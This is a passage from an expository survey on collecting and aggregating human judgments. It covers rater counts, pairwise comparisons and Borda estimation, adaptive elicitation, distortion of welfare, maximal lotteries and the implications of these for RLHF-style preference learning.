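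Other studies appear to disagree about whether to add raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the opposite for ranking AI systems: rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The variance formula explains why more items can be better. If we want an average score, and we treat items as the people in the formula and raters as the repeats, then adding items for a fixed total nk shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. That argument doesn't apply when we need to know how opinion divides on each item.

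It also assumes that every rating comes from a different person, whereas most raters judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect of this clustering by resampling real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). In the toxicity data, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored this, 500 ratings seemed enough to separate two models by majority answers, but they needed 2,500 when they kept each rater's answers together. In the chatbot safety data, where 123 people each rated all 350 conversations, accounting for shared raters raised the p-value for 5,000 ratings from 0.019 to 0.045, which is only just significant.

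A fixed number of raters per item also wastes effort on the items that everyone agrees about. Measuring a 60–40 split takes about five times as many raters as measuring a 95–5 split with the same precision. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) therefore suggests predicting which items will be divisive and assigning more raters to those. In its experiments, predicted disagreement correlated moderately with actual disagreement. But the models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps, where extra raters would be most useful. A safer plan is to start with a few raters on every item and add more wherever they disagree.

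## How much of each person's ranking must be collected?

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that everyone who answers ranks every state, which is a lot of work when the list is long. A comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k rankings. Ten states have 3.6 million possible rankings, so sorting them takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and sorting 100 states takes at least 525. Long lists may also make the answers worse. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) cites experiments in which voters who faced six candidates instead of three spent less effort learning their positions and relied more on arbitrary shortcuts. On Polis, an online platform where users write opinions and vote on each other's, there can be too many opinions for anyone to read, so each user sees only some.

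A partial ballot can save people the work of reading the states and reporting their preferences. Which of these tasks people can skip depends on the voting rule.

### Random pairs

The Borda count needs very little from each person. Suppose we pick a person at random, show them two random states, record which they prefer, and repeat with a new person and a new pair. The share of its comparisons that a state wins is an unbiased estimate of its Borda score, for a simple reason:

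1. When state x appears, its opponent is equally likely to be any of the other m − 1 states.
2. The chance that x wins is therefore the average, over all its possible opponents, of the share of people who prefer x.
3. That average is the Borda score of x.

With enough comparisons, the estimates therefore approach the true Borda scores, although nobody has ranked the whole list.

To count the comparisons, we can reuse the argument for complete rankings, with a score of 1 for the winner of each comparison and 0 for the loser. Estimating every Borda score to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, then takes ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) appearances per state. Each comparison covers two states, so if all states appear equally often, the total is

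N = m ln(2m/δ) / (4ε²).

An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 6,000 comparisons for 10 states and 83,000 for 100. With complete rankings, the same guarantee for 100 states requires 1,659 rankings, or roughly 870,000 comparisons if each person needs 525 to rank them all.

*Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2015) proved a similar result with a constant eight times as large. In this version, the participants are the whole population, and each may answer many questions. The total number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on the number of participants. If the participants are a sample from a larger population, there must also be enough of them to represent it.

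### The Finnish experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the method in 2013, when Finland's Ministry of the Environment invited the public to help revise the law on off-road traffic, such as snowmobiles. Participants proposed ideas and then judged them. One topic was whether someone could set up a route across private land against the owner's wishes. Its five proposals ranged from never allowing this to allowing it whenever a route is needed.

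In the judging stage, 308 people evaluated 240 ideas on 41 topics, with 2 to 15 ideas per topic. Each person received about 84 tasks on average: 44 star ratings, 25 comparisons and 15 short rankings. The researchers split the rankings into pairs, which gave 72,003 comparisons in all.

They then shuffled each topic's comparisons into a random order and added them one at a time, giving a point to the winner of each. At each step, they measured the error ε as the largest gap between any idea's estimated score and its score from all the comparisons. An error of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 Borda scale puts every score within 0.05 of its final value, so any two ideas more than 0.1 apart are in the right order. In one topic, everyone had ranked all five proposals, which gave 3,080 comparisons. In one run on that topic, the error stayed below 0.1 after 281 comparisons and below 0.05 after 764. The order of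 the proposals was already correct at both points.

Across the topics, the total number of comparisons needed grew roughly linearly with the number of proposals, m. It was about 191m − 517 for an error of 0.05 and 84m − 228 for an error of 0.1. If these trends hold for 100 proposals, 1,000 participants would each need to make about 19 comparisons for an error of 0.05, or about 8 for an error of 0.1.

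These estimates are probably too low. No topic had more than 15 ideas, so the estimates for 100 proposals extrapolate far beyond the data. The samples were also drawn from the same comparisons that supplied the "true" scores, so the error had to be zero once all the comparisons were used. This would explain why halving the error took only 2.3 times as many comparisons, rather than the usual four times for random sampling. By the normal approximation, keeping the average largest error among 100 proposals to 0.05 takes about 76 comparisons per person, which is still far less work than ranking all 100. Keeping it to 0.1 takes about 19. Lee and colleagues point out that subtracting a point for each loss halves the number needed, which reduces these figures to about 38 and 9.

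Researchers can also use the same comparisons to look for a Condorcet winner. In a shorter paper with the same title, Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) found one in 38 of the 41 topics. Finding a Condorcet winner by random sampling takes more answers than estimating Borda scores, because several people must judge each pair to show which option the majority prefers. The bound on the number of answers grows as m/ε⁴ instead of m/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

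### Short rankings, top choices and approvals

Ranking a few states at once is faster than comparing them in separate pairs, because people read each state only once. In the Finnish experiment, each extra proposal in a ranking added about 11 seconds. Lee and colleagues measured the information in a ranking of k states as log₂(k!) bits. Compared with single pairs, the time per bit fell by 33% for rankings of three, 48% for four and 63% for six.

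The saving is smaller if the aim is to estimate Borda scores, because the 15 comparisons in a ranking of six outcomes all come from one person and overlap. The last two columns of the table assume that people's rankings are close to random.

| Ballot | Time, from the fitted line | Comparisons it contains | Equivalent number of separate random pairs | Time per equivalent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
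| Pair | 17 seconds | 1 | 1 | 17 seconds |
| Ranking of 3 | 28 seconds | 3 | 2.3 | 12 seconds |
| Ranking of 4 | 39 seconds | 6 | 3.6 | 11 seconds |
| Ranking of 6 | 61 seconds | 15 | 6.4 | 9 seconds |

Rankings of six therefore cut the time by a little over 40%, which is still worthwhile.

We could instead show people a short menu and ask only for their favourite. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (Nguyen, 2022) studies this approach when everyone shares the same underlying utilities and differs only by random noise. Counting how often people choose each state then identifies the top K states with a number of answers that grows as m log m, and no method can improve on that growth. Larger menus reduce the number of answers needed, but with diminishing returns.

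When people really disagree, the number of states on each menu can change the winner. If we show the 100 people random menus of two states, their choices estimate Borda scores, and B wins. Showing them all three states amounts to a plurality vote, which A wins. Menus of intermediate length give rules between Borda and plurality. For example, with ten states and random menus of three, a state gets one point from each person for every possible menu in which it would be that person's favourite. A first place is therefore worth 36 points, a second place 28, a third place 21, and so on down to zero for the last two places.

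Approval ballots are quick because people can judge one state at a time, as they do on Polis. A person who approves five states out of ten reveals 25 of their 45 pairwise preferences. The other 20 depend on where the person draws the line, so they are not a random selection. Approvals collected on random subsets of states give an unbiased estimate of each state's approval share, but not of its Borda score.

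Star ratings have a similar weakness. In the Finnish data, a one-star rating was followed by one star 41% of the time and by five stars 16% of the time. A five-star rating was followed by one star 22% of the time and by five stars 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that each rating influences the next, though a mixture of harsh and generous raters would produce the same pattern.

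### What pairs leave out

Pairwise data is enough for some voting rules, however little each person reports. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda, Copeland, maximin and Kemeny rules need only the share of people who prefer x to y, for every pair. Plurality and the single transferable vote need more, as these two populations show:

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
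| A, B, C | 40 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 35 |
| B, C, A | 25 | 25 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 35 |
| C, B, A | 35 | 0 |

In both populations, 60 people prefer B to A, 65 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Asking each person to compare just one pair therefore can't distinguish the two populations, however many people are asked. But in the first population, A wins under plurality and C wins under the single transferable vote, while in the second, B has 60 first places and wins under both rules.

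Showing people more states at a time doesn't solve the problem unless they see the whole list. Halpern and colleagues proved that even if we knew exactly how the population ranks every set of m − 1 of the m states, we might not be able to identify the plurality winner. In the worst case, no method does better than picking a state at random. The same is true for the winner under the single transferable vote.

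The proof makes the order of two states, a and b, depend on how many other states rank above them. In each ranking, a and b are next to each other, with a random set of the other states above them. If that set has an even number of states, a is ahead of b, and if the number is odd, b is ahead. Someone who never sees the whole list cannot tell whether the number is odd or even, so a and b look interchangeable. But only a ever comes first, which happens when no other states are above the two.

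For rules that give points for positions, questions about t states at a time are enough exactly when the points can be written as a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the position. Borda points are linear in the position, so pairs are enough. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the other m − 1 places, which takes a polynomial of degree m − 1, so people must see all m states at once.

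In practice, this is a problem only when people cannot read the whole list. We can ask everyone for their favourite of ten candidates, but when there are thousands of opinions, we should choose a rule such as Borda that can be computed from comparisons between pairs.

Halpern and colleagues also found that computing an exact Borda winner can require asking about on the order of m² different pairs, even if each question shows how the whole population splits on that pair. Random sampling needs only about m log m answers because it allows small errors, while an exact winner may depend on a single pair that nobody asked about.

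Pairwise comparisons can also fail to show how people disagree. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares a population in which all six rankings of a, b and c are equally common with one in which half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair. But in the first, a is equally likely to be ranked first, second or third, so the variance of its rank is 2/3, while in the second, everyone ranks a either first or last, so the variance is 1.

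Calculating this variance requires knowing how often a beats both b and c in the same person's ranking, which separate pairs cannot show. Measuring inequality likewise takes two answers per person instead of one. Ouaguenouni and colleagues proved that groups of three are enough for the variance and for a measure of divisiveness. That measure compares a state's Borda score among people who prefer it to some rival with its score among those who don't. Finer details of the distribution, such as its skewness, require groups of four or more. Pairs are enough if people's preferences fit a known line, or if they follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, though using that model means assuming the structure of the disagreement instead of measuring it.

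The study covers two ways to collect data on larger groups of states. In a *chain*, a person compares two states, then compares the winner with a third, and so on. Finding the favourite of k states this way takes k − 1 comparisons, the fewest possible. A *ranking* takes more comparisons but also reveals the favourite in every smaller group.

Suppose we want to know how often each state comes first in every group of three drawn from ten states, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. There are 120 such groups, and by Hoeffding's inequality each needs about 1,915 people. A chain of three takes two comparisons but covers only one group, so we would need about 230,000 people. A ranking of six states takes up to ten comparisons but covers 20 groups, so about 11,500 people are enough, and the total number of comparisons falls by three-quarters. Chains are better when it is easier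 to find more people than to get more comparisons from each person.

### Choosing the next question

All the methods so far choose their questions without looking at earlier answers. We can often save effort by asking only about what is still uncertain. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) does this by measuring the *regret* of choosing a state, which is how far its score falls short of the winner's. When some preferences are unknown, it calculates the largest regret still possible.

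Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are choosing among A, B and C by the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second. Ann ranks them A, B, C. We know only that Ben prefers B to C, and that Cal prefers B to A.

To find the largest possible regret of choosing B instead of A, we fill in the missing preferences in the way that most favours A. Ann already gives A one point more than B. If Ben ranks A first, he also gives A one point more. Cal prefers B, so the best case for A is that Cal gives it only one point less. In total, B could fall short of A by one point. The same calculation for each pair gives this table:

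| Choice | Worst shortfall against A | Against B | Against C | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | | none | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | | 5 |

B is the safest choice because it can be at most one point worse than the winner. It is the *minimax-regret* choice, the state whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The next question should reduce the remaining risk that A beats B. We already know how Ann and Cal compare the two, so we ask Ben. If he prefers B, then B is certain to win. If he prefers A, his ranking must be A, B, C, and A is certain to win or tie. Either answer reduces the largest possible regret to zero, so we can stop without knowing Cal's opinion of C. Asking Cal about C first would have left a largest possible regret of one point, whatever the answer.

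Lu and Boutilier use the same approach for larger groups. At each step, they find the safest state and its most dangerous rival, then ask the question that could reduce the gap most if the answer is favourable. They stop when the regret is zero or small enough to accept.

The safest choice can be a state that cannot win. In one of their examples, each of 41 voters approves two states. State b certainly has 20 approvals, and either a or c has at least 21, though we don't know which, so b cannot win. But b would be at most 11 approvals short of the winner, while a or c could be 21 short. If we have to decide before asking anything else, b is a sensible compromise.

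The researchers tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on ballots from Ireland's 2002 election in the Dublin North constituency, which had 12 candidates. The table shows the average number of comparisons per person needed to be certain of the Borda winner.

| Data | Minimax regret | Random useful questions | Sorting the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 11.8 | 20.6 | 25 |
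| Dublin North | 18.6 | 31.2 | 33 |

Accepting some regret reduces the number of questions much further. In the Dublin election data, fewer than six comparisons per person reduced the largest possible regret to 18% of its initial value, while randomly chosen comparisons took 24 per person to do the same. When people instead named their favourite, then their second choice, and so on, reaching certainty took an average of 3.4 answers per person for the sushi data and 5.5 for the election.

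The Dublin test used only the 3,662 ballots that ranked every candidate, out of nearly 44,000, and those voters may not be typical. In simulations, the method needed more questions when people's rankings varied more. The method can also be slow to run because each question depends on all the earlier answers and people may have to wait for one another.

Certainty requires many comparisons, even with well-chosen questions. It took about 59,000 for the sushi data. By the formula for random pairs, about 6,000 comparisons would let you estimate every Borda score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, which is enough to find the winner if it leads by more than 0.1.

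### The price of certainty

Some of this effort is unavoidable. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) studied how many bits voters must send in the worst case to decide an election, given the best possible choice of questions. The table leaves out constant factors. The Bucklin rule uses the smallest k at which some state is in the top k on more than half the ballots.

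| Rule | Bits per voter grow as | Value for 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | 7 |
| Single transferable vote | (log m)² | 44 |
| Bucklin | m | 100 |
| Borda, Copeland | m log m | 664 |

A complete ranking also takes about m log m bits, so no method for Borda or Copeland can guarantee a large saving over collecting the whole ranking. The exact growth rate for the single transferable vote was unknown until *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proved that Conitzer and Sandholm's method for it is the best possible, apart from a constant factor.

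That method asks everyone for their favourite, eliminates the state with the fewest supporters, and asks only those supporters for their next choice. When i states remain, the least supported has at most 1/i of the voters, so with 100 states the extra questions average at most 1/100 + 1/99 + ... + 1/3 per voter, or about 3.7. Including the initial question, voters give fewer than five answers on average, and each answer takes about log m bits.

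The single transferable vote therefore requires people to read the whole list but report little about it. With the Borda count, nobody has to see more than two states at a time, but determining the result with certainty can require almost every comparison from everyone.

Asking about random pairs avoids this limit because the answers don't prove the result. Lee and colleagues explain that the limit applies to any method whose answers would convince a sceptic that the winner is right, or even approximately right. Answers to random questions convince only people who trust that the organisers chose the questions at random. A public body that expects a dispute may therefore need either a verifiable random draw or far more data.

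Planning the questions can also be hard. *Vote Elicitation*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, considers an organiser who already knows how everyone will vote and wants to collect the fewest complete ballots that settle the result. This problem is computationally hard (NP-complete) for approval, Borda, Copeland and maximin, but easy for plurality, where the organiser starts with the winner's supporters. For the single transferable vote, just checking whether the ballots collected so far settle the result is NP-complete, even with only one ballot missing. Lu and Boutilier's method can choose each question in a few milliseconds because it doesn't look for the best possible plan.

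Adaptive questions also give people new ways to vote strategically. If Ben knows how the method works, he can infer from being asked about A and B that they are the main contenders, and answer accordingly. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that this gives an unfair advantage to people who answer later. Asking about random pairs avoids this problem because the questions don't depend on anyone else's answers.

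## Can more ballots show how strongly people care?

Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer A to B and would each gain 1 unit of welfare if A won. The other 40 strongly prefer B and would each gain 5 units if B won. A wins the vote 60 to 40, but B would add 200 units of welfare and A only 60. If people always pick the one they prefer, no number of comparisons between A and B can show that B is better. A million answers would measure the 60 to 40 split very precisely, but the split would be the same if B's supporters gained only 1 unit each, in which case A would be better.

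If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, B still brings more welfare when its supporters gain more than 1.5 times as much per person as A's. This threshold falls as the vote gets closer, to about 1.22 for a 55 to 45 split.

### Whether strengths can be compared

The totals of 200 and 60 assume that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone. Arrow denied this and wrote that comparing utility between people "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to economists such as Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins. Choices between gambles can show how strongly one person feels about different states. If someone is indifferent between getting their second choice for certain and a coin flip between their first and last choices, the second choice lies halfway between the other two on their scale. But the scale has no natural unit. Multiplying all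 of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices but gives them ten times the weight in the total. If we multiplied the gains of A's supporters by five, A would win by 300 to 200.

Other economists accept such comparisons. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a social welfare function that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. He held that whether the weights are objective or a value judgment depends on how much we know about the people involved. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that such comparisons are the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem. The results below all need a common scale, and each assumes one.

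### How much welfare a ranking can lose

Even complete rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one state to another. *Distortion* measures how much welfare a rule can lose as a result. It is the welfare of the best state divided by the welfare of the state the rule chooses, in the worst case consistent with the ballots. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost.

*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues) assumes that each person has one unit of utility to divide among the m states. Suppose there are ten states, half the people rank a first, the other half rank b first, and the rule picks a. These rankings are consistent with a's supporters valuing every state equally, at 0.1, while b's supporters give 1 to b and nothing to the rest. The average utility is then 0.55 for b and 0.05 for a, so picking a loses a factor of 11. Picking b could lose just as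 much if the two groups' strengths of preference were reversed. Tossing a coin between a and b gives an average of 0.30, which reduces the loss in this case to a factor of 1.8.

Lotteries reduce the worst-case loss but can't eliminate it. Suppose there are 100 states and ten equal groups of people, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a chance of 10% or less. If only that state's supporters care about the result, choosing it would produce at least 5.7 times as much total welfare as the lottery does on average. Boutilier and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as √m for every rule, where m is the number of states, and they found a lottery that nearly achieves this rate.

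A simpler lottery does almost as well. It gives a state 1/k points for each ballot that ranks it kth. A state in kth place can be worth at most 1/k to the voter, because the k − 1 states above it are worth at least as much and the voter's values for all states add up to 1. A state's total points are therefore an upper limit on its welfare. Half the time the lottery picks a state with probability proportional to its points, and half the time it picks one with all states equally likely.

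These losses arise even when everyone submits a complete ranking, so a larger sample can't reduce them. But they are worst cases. If each person's utility for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the Borda count gives the highest expected welfare of any rule. With three states, the average utility is 0.75 for a first choice, 0.5 for a second and 0.25 for a third. These equal steps match Borda's points.

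The assumption behind this result makes all rankings equally likely, which is unrealistic. It is more practical to measure people's utilities in a sample of past decisions and choose the points for each place that would have produced the most welfare. If we choose only how many top places earn a point, the number of past decisions needed grows as log(m/δ)/ε², where ε is the welfare we are willing to lose.

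### Extra people as protection against a bad draw

*Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) gets much smaller losses by assuming that people and states are points in a space, and that a state is worse for a person the farther away it is. Picking the favourite of one random person then gives a total distance that is on average at most three times the minimum, but a single draw can do much worse. If 90% of people are at A and 10% at B, the draw picks B one time in ten, and the total distance to B is nine times the total distance to A.

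Drawing a few more people makes a bad result much less likely. Fain and colleagues studied two methods.

- Draw k people, ask each for their favourite, and let the whole population choose among these favourites by the Copeland rule. The chance that the winner costs more than c times the minimum is at most about (11/c)^k in a large population.
- Draw 2k − 1 people and let only them vote on their favourites. The chance is then at most (17/c)^k.

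In the example, drawing two people for the first method reduces the chance of choosing B from 10% to 1%, because both would have to come from B. Drawing three people for the second reduces it to 2.8%. Neither guarantee depends on the number of people or states, but the constants make both weak. When nine people vote among themselves, the guarantee is only that the cost will stay within 34 times the minimum with 97% probability.

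The methods did better in a simulation based on the 2015 participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents chose among 23 projects with a limit of $600,000. There were more than 8 million possible sets of projects. The researchers measured the distance between two budgets by how much they overlapped and ran each method 1,000 times on the 945 ballots. Including a few more people made the results more consistent and, on average, better than using one random person's budget. The ballots recorded only each resident's own budget, so the researchers had to infer how residents would rank other people's.

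The distance assumption also weakens the opening example. B's supporters can gain 5 only if A and B are at least 5 apart. A's supporters gain 1, so they must be at least 2 from A and 3 from B. If each distance is as small as possible, the total distance is 320 for A and 180 for B. B is still better, but only by a factor of 1.8, because under this assumption people with a weak preference are badly served by both states. That may be reasonable when choosing a clinic's site, but people can also have a weak preference because both states suit them well.

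### What inconsistent answers reveal

So far, everyone has always answered according to their true preference. Real people may answer less consistently when they care less, so their inconsistency can help show how strongly they care. Suppose each person's chance of choosing A is one half plus a tenth of their gain from A. A's supporters choose it 60% of the time and B's supporters never do, so A gets 36% of the answers and B wins. We can calculate the exact average gain from choosing A from this share: 10 × (0.36 − 0.5) = −1.4 units per person. An ordinary vote count would measure welfare if choice probabilities always rose in a straight line with strength of preference.

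In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens out for strong preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how this flattening affects welfare in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person has their own utilities u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where β sets how steep the curve is. When the difference in utility is as large as possible, a person picks the worse state about once in 150 times if β is 5 and once in 22,000 if β is 10.

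On this scale, the gains in the opening example become 0.2 and 1. If β is 5, A gets 44% of the answers and B wins, as it should. If β is 10, A gets 53% and wins. As β increases, the curve gets steeper and the result gets closer to a plain head count.

Steep curves also allow very different populations to produce the same data. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for state a and 0 for every other state. The other 95.2% have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every other state. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, so if each person answers only once, nothing in the data distinguishes a from the other states, even though its average utility is five times as high as any of theirs. With many states, any rule will almost certainly fail to choose state a, however many people answer.

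Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

once there are many states. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Unlike the √m loss with perfectly consistent rankings, it stays bounded as the number of states grows. For steep curves, the Borda winner can lose at least about twice this factor and at most about its square. The same range applies to RLHF when it simply picks the response with the highest score, since those scores usually follow Borda's order.

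### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* achieves the best possible guarantee. It chooses a state at random, with probabilities set so that the chosen state wins at least half the vote on average against any rival. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In a majority cycle, the lottery divides the probability among the states.

In the earlier cycle, 67% of people preferred A to B, 68% preferred B to C and 65% preferred C to A. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 36%, B with 30% and C with 34%. Against B, for example, it draws A 36% of the time and wins by 34 points, and it draws C 34% of the time and loses by 36 points. The expected gain and loss cancel exactly, as they also do against A and C.

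The proof of the guarantee is short. With β = 10, it goes as follows.

1. Two straight lines bound the S-shaped curve. For any person, the chance of preferring x to y, minus one half, is at most about 2.5u(x) − 0.5u(y).
2. Averaging over the population gives the same inequality for the average utilities of x and y.
3. The lottery gets at least half the vote against every state, including the best one. So 2.5 times the lottery's average utility, minus 0.5 times the best state's, cannot be negative.
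4. The best state therefore has at most five times the lottery's average utility.

The lottery needs only the vote shares for each pair, and adding copies of a state doesn't affect the other states' chances, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes. Under Borda, copies can change how the other states rank. But a small sampling error can reverse the lottery's result. If A's share against B moves from 50.1% to 49.9%, A's chance of winning a two-state contest falls from 100% to zero.

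With two states, the majority's choice has the same guarantee as the lottery, according to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026). In the opening example with β = 10, if each person gets nothing from the state they like less, choosing A loses a factor of 3.3, within the limit of 5. The Copeland rule also avoids lotteries, and its worst-case loss is at most twice that of a maximal lottery for any number of states. Rules that rely mainly on first choices can lose far more.

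Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under such a limit, relative to the best model the limit allows, while RLHF's worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β.

### Asking the same person again

If each person makes two or more comparisons, a rule can use patterns within one person's answers, so the limit no longer applies to every rule. It still applies to rules that are unlikely to choose a *Condorcet loser*, a state that loses every one-to-one contest. A tiny change to the example with β = 10 makes state a lose narrowly to every other state, though its average utility is still nearly five times theirs. Whether a rule should choose a in that case is a question of values that more data cannot settle.

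Repeating the same comparison can reveal strength of preference more directly. If β is 5 and someone picks A 73% of the time, the formula implies that they gain 0.2 from it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, ranking by average utility requires the number of repeats per person and task to grow as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the gap to detect. Growth at that rate is also enough. A randomised method that varies the number of repeats needs only a constant number on average.

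This approach assumes that β is the same for everyone. If some people answer more carefully than others, the formula will give too high an estimate of how strongly they feel.

### How one comparison can be enough

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gives the more hopeful result that one comparison per person can identify the state with the highest welfare, even if people always answer consistently. The result assumes that each state has d numerical features. For a text, these could be the numbers a language model uses to represent it. Each person has a weight for every feature, and their utility for a state is the weighted sum of its features.

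Suppose possible sites for a park differ only in how far north they are and how large their playgrounds are. Site A is 5 units further north than site B, and their playgrounds are the same size.

| Group | Weight on north | Weight on playground | Gain from A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 40 people | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Average | −0.28 | 0.59 | −1.4 |

These are the gains from the opening example. Utility is a weighted sum, so we can calculate any park's average utility from the average weights alone. We can estimate those average weights from one answer per person, as follows.

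1. Choose a random direction in the space of features, represented by an arrow of length 1. It might mean "further north, with a smaller playground".
2. Find two parks that differ in that direction, and ask a random person whether they prefer the first.
3. If they do, record the arrow. If not, record zero.
4. Average the records over everyone, and divide by a constant that depends only on the number of features.

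The method works because the arrows a person accepts are spread symmetrically around that person's weights. The sideways parts cancel, so the average arrow points in the same direction as the weights. Everyone's weights have the same length in this model (each person's squared weights add up to 1), so the same constant corrects everyone's answers. Averaging the corrected answers over the population therefore gives the average of everyone's weights.

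Direct comparisons between A and B would still split 60 to 40 in favour of A, but the random questions also include trade-offs. A's supporters refuse a park one unit further north if its playground is half a unit smaller, which shows how little they care about the location. By the normal approximation, asking about 80 people one random question each is enough to show with 95% confidence that B has higher welfare.

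In general, estimating the average weights with an error of length at most ε takes on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) people. A variance calculation suggests that roughly πd/ε² people keep the typical error near ε. For an error of 0.1, that is about 3,100 people with 10 features and 310,000 with 1,000. The factor d appears because the estimate has to be accurate about every possible state. Comparing two particular states that differ by one unit takes about 310 people for the same typical error, however many features there are.

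### Why this does not contradict the opening example

The result relies on two assumptions that the opening example doesn't make. The first is that everyone's weights have the same length. Suppose A's supporters don't care about playgrounds, so their weights are 0.2 and 0. They would answer every question as if their weights were 1 and 0, so the method would estimate the average weight on north as +0.2 instead of −0.28 and choose A. Equal length gives everyone the same amount of caring to divide among the features, much as Boutilier and colleagues gave everyone one unit of utility to divide among the states. Both approaches make people's utilities comparable.

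The second assumption is that we can ask about any combination of features. If A and B are the only possible parks, we can only ask people which of the two they prefer, and their answers show only the 60 to 40 split. A language model comes closer to meeting this condition because it can produce many kinds of responses, but generating a pair that differs in exactly the right direction is an engineering problem. Gölz and colleagues made neither assumption, so they found that one comparison per person can fail to identify the best state even with unlimited data.

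### Indifference or an even split?

Average welfare ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who dislikes inequality would prefer the first. One way to account for inequality is to subtract a multiple α of the standard deviation from the average. With α = 0.5, the first response scores 2 and the second 1.5.

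One comparison per person cannot support such a judgment. Imagine two towns planning a park.

- In the first, half the people want it further north and half further south, all equally strongly, and nobody cares about the playground.
- In the second, half want a larger playground and half a smaller one, all equally strongly, and nobody cares about the location.

Every question that matters to anyone splits both towns 50 to 50, because each person has an exact opposite and people who are indifferent to a question answer it at random. Moving the park north would bitterly divide the first town and leave everyone in the second indifferent, but the two towns' answers would look the same.

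Two questions per person can distinguish the towns. We ask each person whether they would like the park one unit further north with a playground one unit larger, and then whether they would like the same move with a playground one unit smaller. Each person's two answers match in the first town and differ in the second. More generally, we can average the product of each person's two recorded arrows to learn how the weights vary together, and then calculate the variance of people's utility for any state.

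This takes on the order of (d/ε²) log(d/δ) people, hardly more than for the average weights. But the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the guaranteed error in the final score shrinks only as √ε, and halving that error can take 16 times as many people.

Two comparisons per person are enough in principle to identify the entire distribution of weights, but estimating its finer details may require too many people. For example, the fourth moment depends heavily on people with extreme weights. The proven bound on the number of people needed to estimate it grows as d^14 with two comparisons each and as d² with four, ignoring logarithmic factors.

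Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, found a similar limit without assuming that utility is a weighted sum. Anonymous yes-or-no answers cannot show how many people have no real preference unless people are allowed to abstain. Detecting lasting disagreement requires repeated questions, as in the earlier example of the two camps.

### Asking for a grade

We can also ask people how strongly they feel. In the first town, half the people would say they strongly prefer a site further north, and in the second nobody would. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of weights for almost any threshold of "strongly". The threshold must be the same for everyone, and the two states in each question must differ by a fixed amount. The proof doesn't give the number of people needed. Halpern and colleagues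 mention that the time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

If people in the opening example can report their gains as numbers, with A's supporters answering +1 and B's supporters −5, a random sample of 14 people has a 96% chance of showing that B has higher welfare. It takes about 65 people to establish with 95% confidence that A has more supporters. But people who want to win have a reason to exaggerate. If everyone reports +5 or −5, the ratings contain no more information than a head count, and A wins again.

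Graded answers also need suitable analysis. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used answers from up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had answered.

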